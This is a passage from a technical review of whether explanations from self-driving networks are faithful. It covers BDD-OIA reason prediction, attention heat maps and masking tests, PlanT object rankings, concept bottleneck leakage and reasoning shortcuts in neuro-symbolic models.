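Ling and colleagues kept the object selection but gave each action its own selector, since a left turn and a stop depend on different parts of the street. This makes it easier to see which objects the network kept for each action. They also added a measure of uncertainty to the outputs. For each action and reason, the network divides a total of 1 between "absent", "present" and "uncertain". If it assigns 0.6 to "present" and 0 to "absent", the remaining 0.4 is uncertainty. In a second round of training, they gave more weight to images on which the network's predictions were wrong or uncertain.

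On the reduced dataset, the best version scored 0.727 on actions and 0.603 on reasons, compared with 0.665 and 0.452 for Xu and colleagues' network retrained on the same images. The new treatment of uncertainty accounted for most of the gain in reasons, raising that score to 0.595 on its own. The improved network gave more reasons and found 67.3% of those the annotators had marked, up from 40.6%, but the share of its reasons that matched the annotators' labels fell from 71.2% to 60.6%.

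The uncertainty value indicates how confidently the network predicts that a reason applies to the scene, not how likely the reason is to have caused the action. In the brake-light example, the network could correctly predict with complete certainty that the light is red while the car stops because of the brake lights. Ling and colleagues compared selected scenes to show that their network picks more sensible objects, but they didn't alter those objects to see whether the action changed.

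#### Giving the action to the reason output

Hosseini Azad and colleagues criticise earlier networks because the part that produces the reasons has no information about the decision. In their network, the four action probabilities go into the reason output together with the image features:

$$M(x) = \bigl(M_a(x),\; M_r(x, M_a(x))\bigr).$$

Here $M_a$ computes the action from the image *x*, and $M_r$ computes the reason from the image and the action. Changing the action can therefore change the reason, but not the other way around, so this link doesn't make the reason a causal explanation of the action.

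Giving the action to the reason output could even make the explanations less truthful. In the example's 25 scenes where the light is green but the car stops for brake lights, a separate reason output correctly gives "light is green". A reason output that also receives "stop" may give "light is red" instead, because it has learned that stopping usually goes with a red light. The explanation would then fit the action better but be false. Hosseini Azad and colleagues did not check for this.

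They trained a version whose reason output received the human-labelled actions instead of the network's own. Its reason score was 0.607, compared with 0.551 for the standard version. They take this as evidence that having the right decision helps the network explain it. A simpler explanation is that the action labels reveal part of the answer. If the annotator marked "stop", "traffic light" becomes more likely and "road is clear" less likely. The version with the human labels had the best reason score of all, even though it was explaining decisions it had not made.

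Hosseini Azad and colleagues also propose a joint F1 score, which counts a pair as correct only if both the action and the reason match the labels. Their network scored 0.487 and NLE-DM scored 0.462. F1 is not a share of cases, so the score doesn't support their interpretation that the network made the right decision for the right reason in 48.73% of cases. It also can't establish that the network chose the action because of that reason. In the brake-light example, both outputs are right in 95% of the scenes, although the reason never causes the action.

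In a rainy scene, the network correctly gave an obstacle on the left as a reason but still output "turn left". In another scene, it correctly output "turn right" but gave "no lane on the right" as the reason. These are only two images, but they show that the predicted reason and action can contradict each other even with the added connection.

#### Taking the explanation from the action score

Hu and colleagues did not train their model on the 21 reasons. It receives objects located by a detector and sentences about the scene written by GPT-4V. It gives each object and each sentence a score for every action. To score an action, it averages the 16 highest object scores and combines the result with the highest sentence score:

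$$\text{action score} = 0.8 \times \text{average of top 16 objects} + 0.2 \times \text{top sentence}.$$

The explanation consists of these same objects and this sentence. This ties the explanation to the action more closely than in the other networks, because the items shown to the user are terms in the sum that gives the action.

The sentence still has limited influence. Suppose the objects average 0.70 for "stop", the best sentence scores 0.90, and the car stops above 0.5. The total is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.74. If the sentence scored zero, the total would be 0.56 and the car would still stop. In this case, a user who reads only "a pedestrian is crossing in front of the car" sees the part of the explanation that did not change the decision.

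A high score also doesn't show that the named object produced it. Before the model scores an object, it mixes that object's features with those of other objects and the whole scene, so the score for a pedestrian can depend partly on brake lights. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the sentences. They say the sentence features come mainly from the whole scene, so the model may not make full use of the words.

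To correct this, they gave GPT-4V the sentences and the correct decision for each training scene, and asked which sentences supported the decision. They then trained an added module to score those sentences higher. GPT-4V chose the sentences to fit the decision, as in a rationalization, but its choices also affect later actions because the new scores enter the sum. With the added module, the average F1 over the four actions rose from 0.732 to 0.748.

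The model has the highest action score in the table, 0.762, even though it was not trained on the human reasons. It uses 15 frames of video, which gives it an advantage over the network of Xu and colleagues. With a single frame, it scored 0.750. Labels for the 21 reasons are therefore one way to improve action prediction, but they are not necessary.

Hu and colleagues give examples of their explanations, including one where the model picks out a pedestrian crossing the street as the reason for a stop. They did not remove the pedestrian and run the model again.

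## Does attention show which objects the model used?

Many driving networks weight each part of the camera image when they combine its features. These weights form an attention map, which developers can display as a heat map over the image. The network uses the weights to compute the action, so a heat map seems to be better evidence than a reason from a separate output layer. But a large weight on the traffic light shows only that features from that part of the image entered the computation, and those features may have made no difference to the action.

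### Masking the highlighted regions

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), Kim and Canny trained a network to steer using video from a single front camera. They then tested whether the regions with large attention weights affected its steering.

The network divides the image into a grid of 10 × 20 positions, computes 64 features for each position and gives each position an attention weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. A layer with a memory of earlier frames receives the weighted features and predicts how sharply the car should turn. Attention did not noticeably reduce steering accuracy. On recordings from the company Comma.ai, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 degrees for a simpler network without it.

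The test has four steps:

1. Scatter 500 points over the attention map, with more points where the weights are larger.
2. Group points that lie close together and draw an outline around each group.
3. Black out the pixels inside one outline and run the network again.
4. Keep the region in the heat map if the prediction gets worse, and delete it otherwise.

This deleted 62% of the highlighted regions in the Comma.ai recordings and 58% in a second set of highway recordings. Kim and Canny explain that attention has to pick out everything that might matter, and later layers identify what is there. For example, the network gives weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. If there is no sign, the steering stays the same, but the heat map still highlights the bushes.

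In their introduction, Kim and Canny describe the test as a check on the network's output, but in their method section they measure a loss of accuracy, which can miss influences that make the prediction worse. Suppose the human driver steered 5 degrees to the left, while the network predicts 7 degrees because of a shadow on the road. With the shadow blacked out, it predicts 5 degrees. Since the prediction is better without the shadow, a test based on accuracy would delete the shadow from the heat map, even though an engineer would particularly want to know about an influence like that.

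Blacking out a region also adds a dark shape to the scene, and the network may react to that shape. If the lane markings on both sides provide the same information, blacking out one side may not change the steering. The 62% is therefore rough, but it is high enough that we can't assume a highlighted region affected the steering.

### Tying a sentence to the attention map

Kim and colleagues, who collected the BDD-X sentences, used attention to connect a written explanation to a driving network. Their controller receives the last four frames and measurements such as the car's speed, and predicts the acceleration and the change of course. It combines the features $x_i$ from 240 image positions into a weighted sum:

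$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

A second network, the text generator, writes what the car is doing and why. Kim and colleagues built three versions of it:

- With a shared map, the generator receives the controller's weighted sum *y* and has no image attention of its own.
- With a tied map, the generator computes its own attention map, and training penalizes differences from the controller's map.
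- The rationalization baseline also computes its own map, but without a penalty.

All three versions receive the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. The baseline therefore has information about the action, but it isn't tied to the parts of the image that the controller gave weight to.

The penalty for the tied map is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of weights is from another:

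$$L_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\left(\log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i}\right).$$

Here $\alpha^c_{t,i}$ is the controller's weight for position *i* at time *t*, $\alpha^j_{t,i}$ is the generator's weight, and $\lambda_a$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the controller and generator both divide their weight equally between a traffic light and the car ahead, the penalty is zero. If the generator instead puts 0.9 on the light and 0.1 on the car, the penalty is about 0.51 before multiplication by $\lambda_a$.

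Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, then froze it while they trained the generator. So the penalty could change the generator's attention, but the sentences could not affect the driving.

#### The scores

The next table compares the generated reasons with the annotators' reasons. BLEU-4 and CIDEr-D measure overlap in wording, and CIDEr-D gives more credit for distinctive phrases. The sparsity setting $\lambda_c$ determines how strongly training pushes the controller to concentrate attention on a few positions. The last column gives the share of reasons, from 250 randomly chosen clips, that at least two of three human judges rated correct.

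| Version | $\lambda_c$ | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D | Rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 0 | 6.5 | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Shared map | 0 | 7.0 | 62.2 | – |
| Shared map | 100 | 7.1 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Tied map | 0 | 7.0 | 64.2 | – |
| Tied map | 100 | 7.3 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that aligning the maps generally improves the explanations. But the largest gains came with the higher sparsity setting, which the baseline did not have. With the setting at 0, as in the baseline, the shared map improved CIDEr-D by only 0.2 points and the tied map by 2.2. The higher setting also raised the controller's average acceleration error slightly, from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

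Human judges accepted 165 reasons from the tied map, 160 from the baseline and 156 from the shared map, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that the shared map did worst because the controller gives weight to places where a stop sign could be, which may confuse the text generator. If they are right, the shared map scored lowest because it was the version closest to the controller.

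Like the reason scores on BDD-OIA, all of these numbers measure how well a reason matches what a person would say. If the controller's final layers responded to brake lights instead of traffic lights, but its features, attention maps and outputs on the test clips stayed the same, the text generator would receive the same inputs and write the same sentences, so the numbers would not change.

#### What the alignment secures

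Aligning the generator's attention map with the controller's does make the generator less likely to produce a reason based on something the controller gave almost no weight to. In one clip, the controller's attention was on the vehicle in front. The aligned versions' explanation was a slow car ahead, while the baseline's explanation was that the car was turning right.

But both networks can attend to the same region and use different information from it. Suppose a traffic light and a van's brake lights fall in the same grid position of the image. Feature *r* at that position indicates a red traffic light, and feature *b* indicates lit brake lights. The controller could brake only when *b* is high, while the generator writes "the light is red" whenever *r* is high. Their attention maps would match exactly, and the penalty would be zero.

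Some causes of a car's action have no particular location in the image. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical faulty car that stops whenever it rains, while a separate explanation model gives a red light as the reason. Rain affects the whole image, including the part with the traffic light, so a heat map centred on the light would not expose the fault.

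In networks of this type, areas outside the attended region can affect the output, although Kim and colleagues write that they cannot. The network computes the features at each grid position from a patch of surrounding pixels, so an object just outside a highlighted area can still contribute. Kim and Canny's network also initializes its memory from the average features of the whole first image, without attention weights. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even attended regions may have no causal effect, and they leave masking for future work.

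*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) combines attention with an information bottleneck, a part of the network that limits how much information can pass through, to try to make the model use only the important parts of its input. This could make it safer to conclude that the model did not use regions with little attention weight, but it would not show which of two features in a highlighted region determined the action.

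### The dispute about attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing have argued about the same problem. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (Zhu, Wulff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes part of the criticism. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often conflict with other measures of importance, such as gradients, which show how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Serrano and Smith found that removing the parts with the highest weights does not consistently make a model perform worse.

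Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in 2019 that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model as well as its attention weights. For driving, the answer therefore depends on what someone wants the heat map to explain. The map can correctly show how a network distributed its attention weights over the street without showing why the car stopped.

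A conflict with gradients doesn't prove the attention map is wrong either. When a red light and a pedestrian are each enough to stop the car, slightly changing the light may have almost no effect, so its gradient would be close to zero.

#### Correcting the weights on BDD-OIA

Raw attention weights mislead partly because the network multiplies them by feature vectors of different lengths. For example, a position with weight 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.3, while a position with weight 0.2 and a vector of length 4 contributes one of length 0.8.

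Zhu and colleagues corrected for this in a transformer that predicts the four BDD-OIA actions. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of its vector and by a gradient measuring how much the weight affects the score of the chosen action. To remove stray highlights, they averaged the gradients over five copies of the image with slight random noise added.

To test the ranking, they removed up to 20% of the image, starting with the highest-ranked parts, and measured how accurately the network still predicted the human action labels. If a ranking puts the important parts first, accuracy should fall quickly. They ran the test on 1,000 images with three ways of removing a part, and summed the accuracy over the amounts removed, so a lower total indicates a better ranking.

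| What they replaced | Raw attention | Corrected attention |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with the image's average colour | 673 | 644 |
| Patch features, with zeros | 681 | 643 |
| Attention weights, with zeros | 711 | 650 |

Raw attention did worst of the six methods compared, and the corrected version did best, improving on raw attention by 4% to 9%. The comparison didn't include a random ranking, so the results don't show how much better any of the methods is than removing parts of the image at random.

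The test also measures accuracy, as Kim and Canny's method does, rather than changes in the network's own decision. Removing a part that misled the network could improve its accuracy, and the ranking would then score worse for correctly identifying a strong influence.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the heat maps by eye, and counted a flower bed and a distant traffic sign among the unrelated areas that raw attention highlights. A sensible driver would find those areas irrelevant, but the network might have used them. Zhu and colleagues warn that people prefer explanations that match their expectations, and they leave it to future research to determine whether the highlighted pixels are faithful.

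### Ranking vehicles in PlanT

A heat map over pixels still has to be translated into the name of an object. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) avoids this step by giving its planner a list of objects instead of an image. The planner drives in CARLA, a traffic simulator that supplies the position, size, direction and speed of every nearby vehicle. It uses this information and the route to produce a trajectory.

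Renz and colleagues ranked the vehicles by the total attention each one receives across all layers of the network. They tested the ranking with a different driver, a set of hand-written rules that also produced PlanT's training data. At each moment, this rule-based driver had to avoid collisions with information about only the highest-ranked vehicle. They compared its driving score, which combines the distance completed and penalties for violations, with its score when it had information about all the vehicles.

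| How they chose the one vehicle | Share of the normal driving score |
|---|---|
| Nearest vehicle | 29.1% |
| PlanCNN, by masking | 82.8% |
| PlanT, by attention | 96.8% |

PlanT's attention is good at finding the vehicle that matters for safety. In one scene, it gave more weight to a car further ahead that would have caused a collision than to two nearby cars that were driving away quickly. It also made mistakes, such as ranking a car close behind highest instead of the relevant one.

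The test does not show that PlanT's own trajectory depends on the selected vehicle, because PlanT isn't driving in it. PlanT's attention could select the right vehicle even if its later layers used that information badly or not at all.

The comparison with PlanCNN illustrates the problem. PlanCNN is a similar planner without attention, so Renz and colleagues removed one vehicle at a time from its input and ranked the vehicles by how far its trajectory moved. This ranking comes from intervening on the planner itself, so if PlanCNN reacts to the wrong car, the ranking will correctly put that car first, and the rule-based driver will then crash more often. Renz and colleagues conclude that PlanT is more explainable, but PlanCNN may have scored lower because the ranking faithfully reflects how a worse planner reacts.

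PlanT's ranking also can't include the traffic light, because the state of the next light enters the network after the attention layers. When PlanT stops at a red light with other cars nearby, one of those cars will still rank first. An explanation based on this ranking would name that car even if the light alone had caused the stop.

### Shortcuts that editing the input revealed

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) added pedestrians, traffic lights, stop signs and roadworks to the list of objects in *PlanT 2.0*. They studied the planner by changing its input and observing the planned trajectory, without using attention weights. PlanT 2.0 had the highest driving score among the learned planners they compared on Bench2Drive, a set of short test routes, so its faults are not simply those of a weak model.

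In one scene, roadworks with a warning sign and a row of cones block the car's lane, and PlanT 2.0 correctly plans a path around them. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones but left the sign, the planner no longer reacted to the obstacle. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, it still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. In the original scene, the explanation "changing lane because of the roadworks" would be true, and a heat map highlighting the roadworks would look right. Neither would show that the planner responds to the cones and mostly ignores where they are.

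PlanT 2.0 also used the angle of the car itself as a shortcut. In four scenes where oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass an obstacle, Gerstenecker and colleagues turned the car by different amounts and left the traffic as it was. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving. The rule-based driver in the training data only starts turning to pass when the road is clear, so PlanT 2.0 had learned to treat being turned as a sign that it could go.

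A ranking of objects doesn't include the car's own angle. The planner receives positions relative to the car, so turning the car changes every object's coordinates. Attention might stay on the oncoming vehicles throughout, and a passenger would reasonably conclude that the car was taking them into account.

These experiments were run in a simulator, and the planner received exact information about each object. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect camera-based models in the same simulator to have similar faults, because most of the faults come from the training data, but they did not test this.

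### What a heat map can support

A heat map is useful for choosing what to test. If a car brakes on an empty road and the map highlights a red shop sign, an engineer has a good reason to change the sign first. The engineer should also test some areas with little weight, because the cause may be in one of them.

To check the explanation "stopping because the light is red", the engineer still has to change the light to green and keep the rest of the scene the same. A network may give the traffic light the same attention weight whether it is red or green, since it has to process the light to determine its colour. The heat map would then be identical for both colours, even if the network always stops at red and drives on at green. Blacking out the light is less informative than changing its colour, because a network might also stop when it detects no signal where there is usually one.

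If the car drives on at the green light, the red light was necessary for the stop in that scene, and the engineer can conclude this without a heat map.

A stored heat map is therefore much less useful to a crash investigator than the stored camera images and an exact copy of the network. With those, the investigator can change the traffic light, the pedestrian or the car ahead in the images and recompute the action.

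## What if the action is computed only from the named objects?

A heat map shows which parts of an image a network gave weight to, but not what information it used from them. A concept bottleneck is designed to make this clear by computing the action only from scores for named concepts, such as "red light" and "pedestrian". Unlike the reasons in joint prediction, these scores are needed to compute the action.

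Some designers train the part that computes the action, usually as a linear layer that adds up weighted scores. Others write it by hand as traffic rules. Such a model is called neuro-symbolic, because a neural network recognises the concepts and logic derives the action from them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of an image for which the network outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". DeepProbLog, a widely studied neuro-symbolic system, adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that require a stop. Here this gives

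$$P(\text{stop}) = 1 - (1 - 0.9)(1 - 0.2) = 0.92.$$

If an engineer set the red-light score to 0, the probability of stopping would fall to 0.2 and the car would drive on. The explanation "stopping because the light is red" therefore seems faithful without further experiment, but only if the score responds to red lights and carries no information about other things.

### Extra information in the scores

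Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about something other than its concept, and the action layer uses that information. For example, the screen might show "red light" when the score is above 0.5, while the trained action layer stops the car when the score is above 0.3.

| Traffic light | Brake lights ahead | Score for "red light" | Screen | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | On | 0.95 | Red light | Stop |
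| Red | Off | 0.80 | Red light | Stop |
| Green | On | 0.40 | No red light | Stop |
| Green | Off | 0.05 | No red light | Drive on |

The screen shows the traffic light correctly in all four scenes, so a test of concept accuracy would detect no error. But when the light is green, the brake lights make the car stop by changing the score named "red light".

Training can encourage leakage, where the score for an explanation carries extra information about the action. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a bottleneck model that predicts a driver's manoeuvre from a video of the road and a video of the driver's gaze. The model computes 17 explanations and derives the manoeuvre from them with a linear layer. Training minimises the errors in the manoeuvre and the explanations together, so a score that leaks information about the manoeuvre can lower the total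 error. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that bottlenecks remain prone to leakage when concept labels are scarce, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) disputes in its title that such models have a bottleneck at all.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the action layer would stop the leak in the table. It would also prevent a mismatch that can occur even with fixed rules. If DeepProbLog's scores for "red light" and "pedestrian" are both 0.4, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The car stops even though, by these scores, each possible reason for stopping is more likely absent than present. Logic Tensor Networks, a system based on fuzzy logic, avoid this mismatch because they first select the most probable set of concepts and then the action.

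Some bottlenecks are designed to let through information beyond the named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022), Sawada and Nakamura trained a bottleneck on BDD-OIA with added unnamed units, which the network could use for whatever helped it predict the action. This model scored better than an ordinary bottleneck, but its linear layer adds the contributions of named and unnamed units together. Suppose "red light" contributes 0.4 to a stop, an unnamed unit contributes 0.9, and the car stops above 0.8. The unnamed unit is then enough to stop the car without the red light, which is not enough by itself. An explanation that lists only named concepts would leave out the unit that determined the action.

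Computing the action only from named objects is hard when the action is a path. The BDD-OIA bottlenecks only choose among four kinds of action. To plan a path, a model also needs distances and speeds, which a yes-or-no score for "pedestrian" doesn't contain. A designer would have to add such measurements to the list of concepts or let the planner use other features of the image.

### Twenty-seven ways to obey one rule

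A bottleneck without leakage can still fail if its scores respond to the wrong objects. A reasoning shortcut is a wrong assignment of concepts that still yields the right action. It can arise when the training data has labels only for actions, which is common because labelling every concept is expensive.

Suppose the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" is built into the model. The network has to assign a pair of concept values to each of the four possible scenes. The table shows the intended assignment and two shortcuts.

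| Scene | Correct action | Intended concepts | Swapped | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Drive on | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Stop | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Both | Stop | Both | Both | Red light |

All three assignments give the correct action in every scene. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, derived a general way to count them. With β for the rule and α for an assignment of concepts to scenes, the number that fit the training data is

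$$N = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(s)) = \beta(s)\ \text{for every training scene } s\}.$$

The empty scene must map to "neither", because every other pair would stop the car. Each of the other three scenes can map to any of the three pairs that require a stop. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments produce perfect actions, but only one of the 27 is right. The chance of learning the right one isn't necessarily 1 in 27, because training may favour some assignments over others. But the right one fits the action labels no better than the other 26.

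More images of the same four scenes would not reduce the number of assignments that fit the data, but leaving out a scene would increase it. If no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together, that scene can map to any of the four pairs, and 36 assignments fit.

Other measures do reduce it:

- Labelling the concepts in the scene with only a pedestrian leaves 9 assignments. Labelling the scene with only a red light as well leaves 3, and labelling the scene with both leaves 1.
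- A second task can help. Suppose the model must also learn to drive an ambulance that, in an emergency, may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians. The "pedestrian" value then has to be right in every scene, which leaves 4 assignments. What remains open is whether "red light" is also on when a pedestrian is present.
- If the "red light" score can depend only on the traffic light and the "pedestrian" score only on pedestrians, the intended assignment is the only one left.

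The last restriction, called disentanglement, worked very well on simple tasks. Marconato and colleagues trained models to add two handwritten digits, using training data with every combination of digits. They collected 30 nearly perfect models for each of three methods, and between 83% and 100% of these had learned a shortcut, compared with none when disentanglement was used. But each digit has its own image, while traffic lights and pedestrians appear in the same picture of the street. To make the "red light" score depend only on the signal, a designer would already need a detector trained to find signals in the picture.

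The ambulance example also shows why a shortcut matters even if every action so far has been correct. If an engineer installs the merged concepts in an ambulance without further training, the model registers a pedestrian as a red light and, in an emergency, drives on.

### Whether a shortcut explanation is faithful

In the merged model, the variable named "red light" controls the stop. If an engineer sets it to 0, the car drives on. An explanation that cites this variable is correct about which step in the computation led to the action.

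A passenger, however, takes "red light" to mean a light on the street. When the car stops for a pedestrian at a crossing without signals, there is no such light, but Marconato and colleagues point out that a model with this shortcut would still output "red light" as the reason. The explanation then correctly identifies the variable used to compute the action, but misdescribes the street because that variable has the wrong name.

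An object-based explanation is about the object, so it is correct only if the object controls the variable and the variable controls the action. A bottleneck without leaks or side channels guarantees only that the variable controls the action. The object may also control the variable in some scenes but not others. At a real red light, the merged model's explanation is correct because the light did cause the stop.

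Renaming the variables can sometimes repair the explanations. In the swapped model, exchanging the two names makes every explanation correct. In the merged model, the accurate name would be "red light or pedestrian", which under this rule amounts to "something to stop for". The explanation "stopping because there is something to stop for" is faithful, but a passenger learns nothing from it.

Wrong names also undermine formal verification, in which engineers prove that a model always obeys a rule. For example, they could prove that the car stops whenever its "pedestrian" variable is 1. The proof would be valid, but it would not protect a person whose presence doesn't set the variable to 1.

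### Results on BDD-OIA

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA to see how good the concepts are in real street scenes. They chose DeepProbLog because it was the only one of their three systems that guarantees actions consistent with the rules. The scores below are F1, averaged separately over the four actions and the 21 concepts.

| Model | Trained with concept labels? | Actions | Concepts |
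|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | No | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy penalty | No | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | Yes | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| DeepProbLog with both | Yes | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Concepts trained alone, rules added afterwards | Yes | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| Sawada and Nakamura's bottleneck | Yes | 0.708 | 0.621 |

Without concept labels, DeepProbLog chose actions about as well as Sawada and Nakamura's model, but its concepts were much worse. Hard-to-recognise objects or unreliable labels could lower a concept score, but the versions with concept labels reached about 0.60 on the same images, so difficult images can't explain most of the gap. Marconato and colleagues also found that, for some actions, DeepProbLog mapped every combination of concepts to a single one, as in the merged model.

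The variation between training runs supports the same conclusion. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was 0.001 for the action score and 0.062 for the concept score. Different runs seem to have learned different concepts that predict the actions about equally well.

The entropy penalty discourages the network from giving a concept the same value in every image. It raised the concept score without any labels, but it pushes each concept towards being present in half of the images, which is a poor target for a rare concept such as "rider".

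Concept labels gave the largest improvement but lowered the action score by 0.032. They did not help with left turns, because many images labelled as allowing a left turn lack the concepts that would permit it, so the network learned to treat those concepts as absent.

### A synthetic version with new rules

Researchers cannot choose which objects appear together in BDD-OIA. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* therefore introduced SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated traffic scenes with the same actions, concepts and rules as BDD-OIA. Its generator picks an action, chooses concepts that lead to it and renders a matching image.

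The researchers trained five models on it, then tested them on the ambulance problem, in which an emergency changes the rules. The scores are F1 scores, averaged over actions or concepts.

| Model | How it computes the action | Actions | Concepts | Actions under emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | From concepts, by rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | From concepts, by rules | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
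| Concept bottleneck | From concepts, by a linear layer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | From the image | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network using CLIP | From CLIP's image features | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

CLIP is a model trained to match images with text. The last two networks have no concept layer, so the researchers estimated their concepts afterwards from internal features. The two rule-based models were hardly better on concepts than these networks. DeepProbLog would give a passenger a concept-based reason for every action, but building in the traffic rules did not make its concepts much more reliable.

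The concept bottleneck was the best at predicting concepts, helped by about 700 labelled examples covering nine important concepts, but the worst at predicting actions. The researchers suggest that its linear layer is too simple to capture the traffic rules. This gives designers a reason to let other information into the action layer, which raises the action score but makes the explanation less complete.

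All five models performed worse under the emergency rules. This is expected for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, given the merged and swapped concepts. The other three models have no explicit rules to replace, so their drops in performance are harder to interpret. The network using CLIP had the lowest concept score but the smallest drop, so a model's concept score alone doesn't predict how well it performs under new rules.

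### Admitting uncertainty about the concept

A model that can't determine which of two concepts is right could at least give both a low confidence. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) describes a method with this aim. BEARS trains several concept networks one after another. Each must predict the right actions, but is also rewarded for assigning different concepts from the earlier networks. The method then averages their outputs.

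Suppose one network mistakes every pedestrian for a red light, and another mistakes every red light for a pedestrian. Both stop correctly. When a pedestrian appears, the average of their outputs is 0.5 for "red light" and 0.5 for "pedestrian". If both networks recognise green lights, the average is still confident about them.

On BDD-OIA, the researchers measured the models' calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident the models are in a concept and how often they are right about it. For example, a model that is 95% confident but right 40% of the time has an error of 0.55.

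| Concepts | DeepProbLog | With BEARS |
|---|---|---|
| All concepts together | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| For moving forward or stopping | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| For turning right | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| For turning left | 0.59 | 0.02 |

Without needing concept labels, BEARS makes an unjustified "red light" less likely to appear on the screen with high confidence. The calibration error for all concepts together is still large, at 0.58. A low error also doesn't mean that the network recognises the object. Riders are so rare in BDD-OIA that a network could give "rider" a probability of 1% in every image and be almost perfectly calibrated without ever detecting one.

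An engineer can use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to have labelled first. In a task with coloured shapes, BEARS reached over 90% concept accuracy after 50 requests for labels, while choosing at random levelled off at about 75%. The researchers did not report this test for street scenes.

### When the data determine the concepts

Concepts are identifiable if the training data leave only one possible meaning for each. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied identifiability in models that learn the action layer as well as the concepts, which allows many more shortcuts. In the example with red lights and pedestrians, such a model also learns which concept pairs mean "stop". If one pair means "stop", 12 combinations of concepts and action layer give perfect actions. If two do, there are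 96, and if three do, 108. Only 8 of these 216 combinations are correct, even if we count models that swap the two concepts or reverse their values as correct.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if the count of wrong combinations is zero, every model that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts and the right action layer, apart from such exchanges and reversals. They assume that each image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the action, and that the action layer does not gain from spreading probability over several concept values.

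Real driving data can break these conditions. In BDD-OIA, for example, a traffic light named in the label may not appear in the single frame that many networks receive. SDD-OIA's tool for counting shortcuts does not cover BDD-OIA, because BDD-OIA does not meet its technical assumptions.

Other work examines which rules leave concepts ambiguous. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, meaning changes to the concept values that leave every rule satisfied. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, extends this approach to concepts of different kinds, including those of BDD-OIA. (This is a different Xu from the one who built the dataset.)

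For yes-or-no concepts, Xu proves exactly when reversing the values of some concepts accounts for every alternative. This requires the number of concept combinations satisfying the rule to be a power of two. In the example, three pairs satisfy the condition for stopping, so reversals can't account for every alternative. Some of the models differ in what they detect, so an engineer couldn't correct them all by reversing values.

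Xu also trained models on arithmetic with handwritten digits. All 94 shortcuts in the main experiment occurred where the product was zero. When one digit is zero, the other does not affect the product. When a different digit had this effect, the shortcuts occurred with that digit instead. Similarly, under the rule for stopping, the "pedestrian" value does not affect the action when the light is red. This suggests that engineers should look for errors in scenes with more than one reason to stop, although the experiments did not involve driving.

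The analysis also found that "road is clear", one of the 21 BDD-OIA concepts, adds no information because it is true exactly when the values for car, person, rider and other obstacle are all false. Giving it as a reason for moving forward therefore only repeats that those four values are false.

### What concept labels cost

The most reliable remedy is to label the concepts, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of concepts. The 20 independent concepts in the BDD-OIA rules allow 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations. Most will never occur on a street, but no annotator could cover all the rest, so a network has to generalise from labels on a small fraction of the combinations.

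Several researchers have tried to use fewer labels. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* uses one labelled example per concept to match names to meanings. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also builds concepts around typical examples, and reports fewer shortcuts on BDD-OIA. One example can distinguish a red light from a pedestrian, but it is less clear that it can distinguish a red light from the brake lights that usually appear with it.

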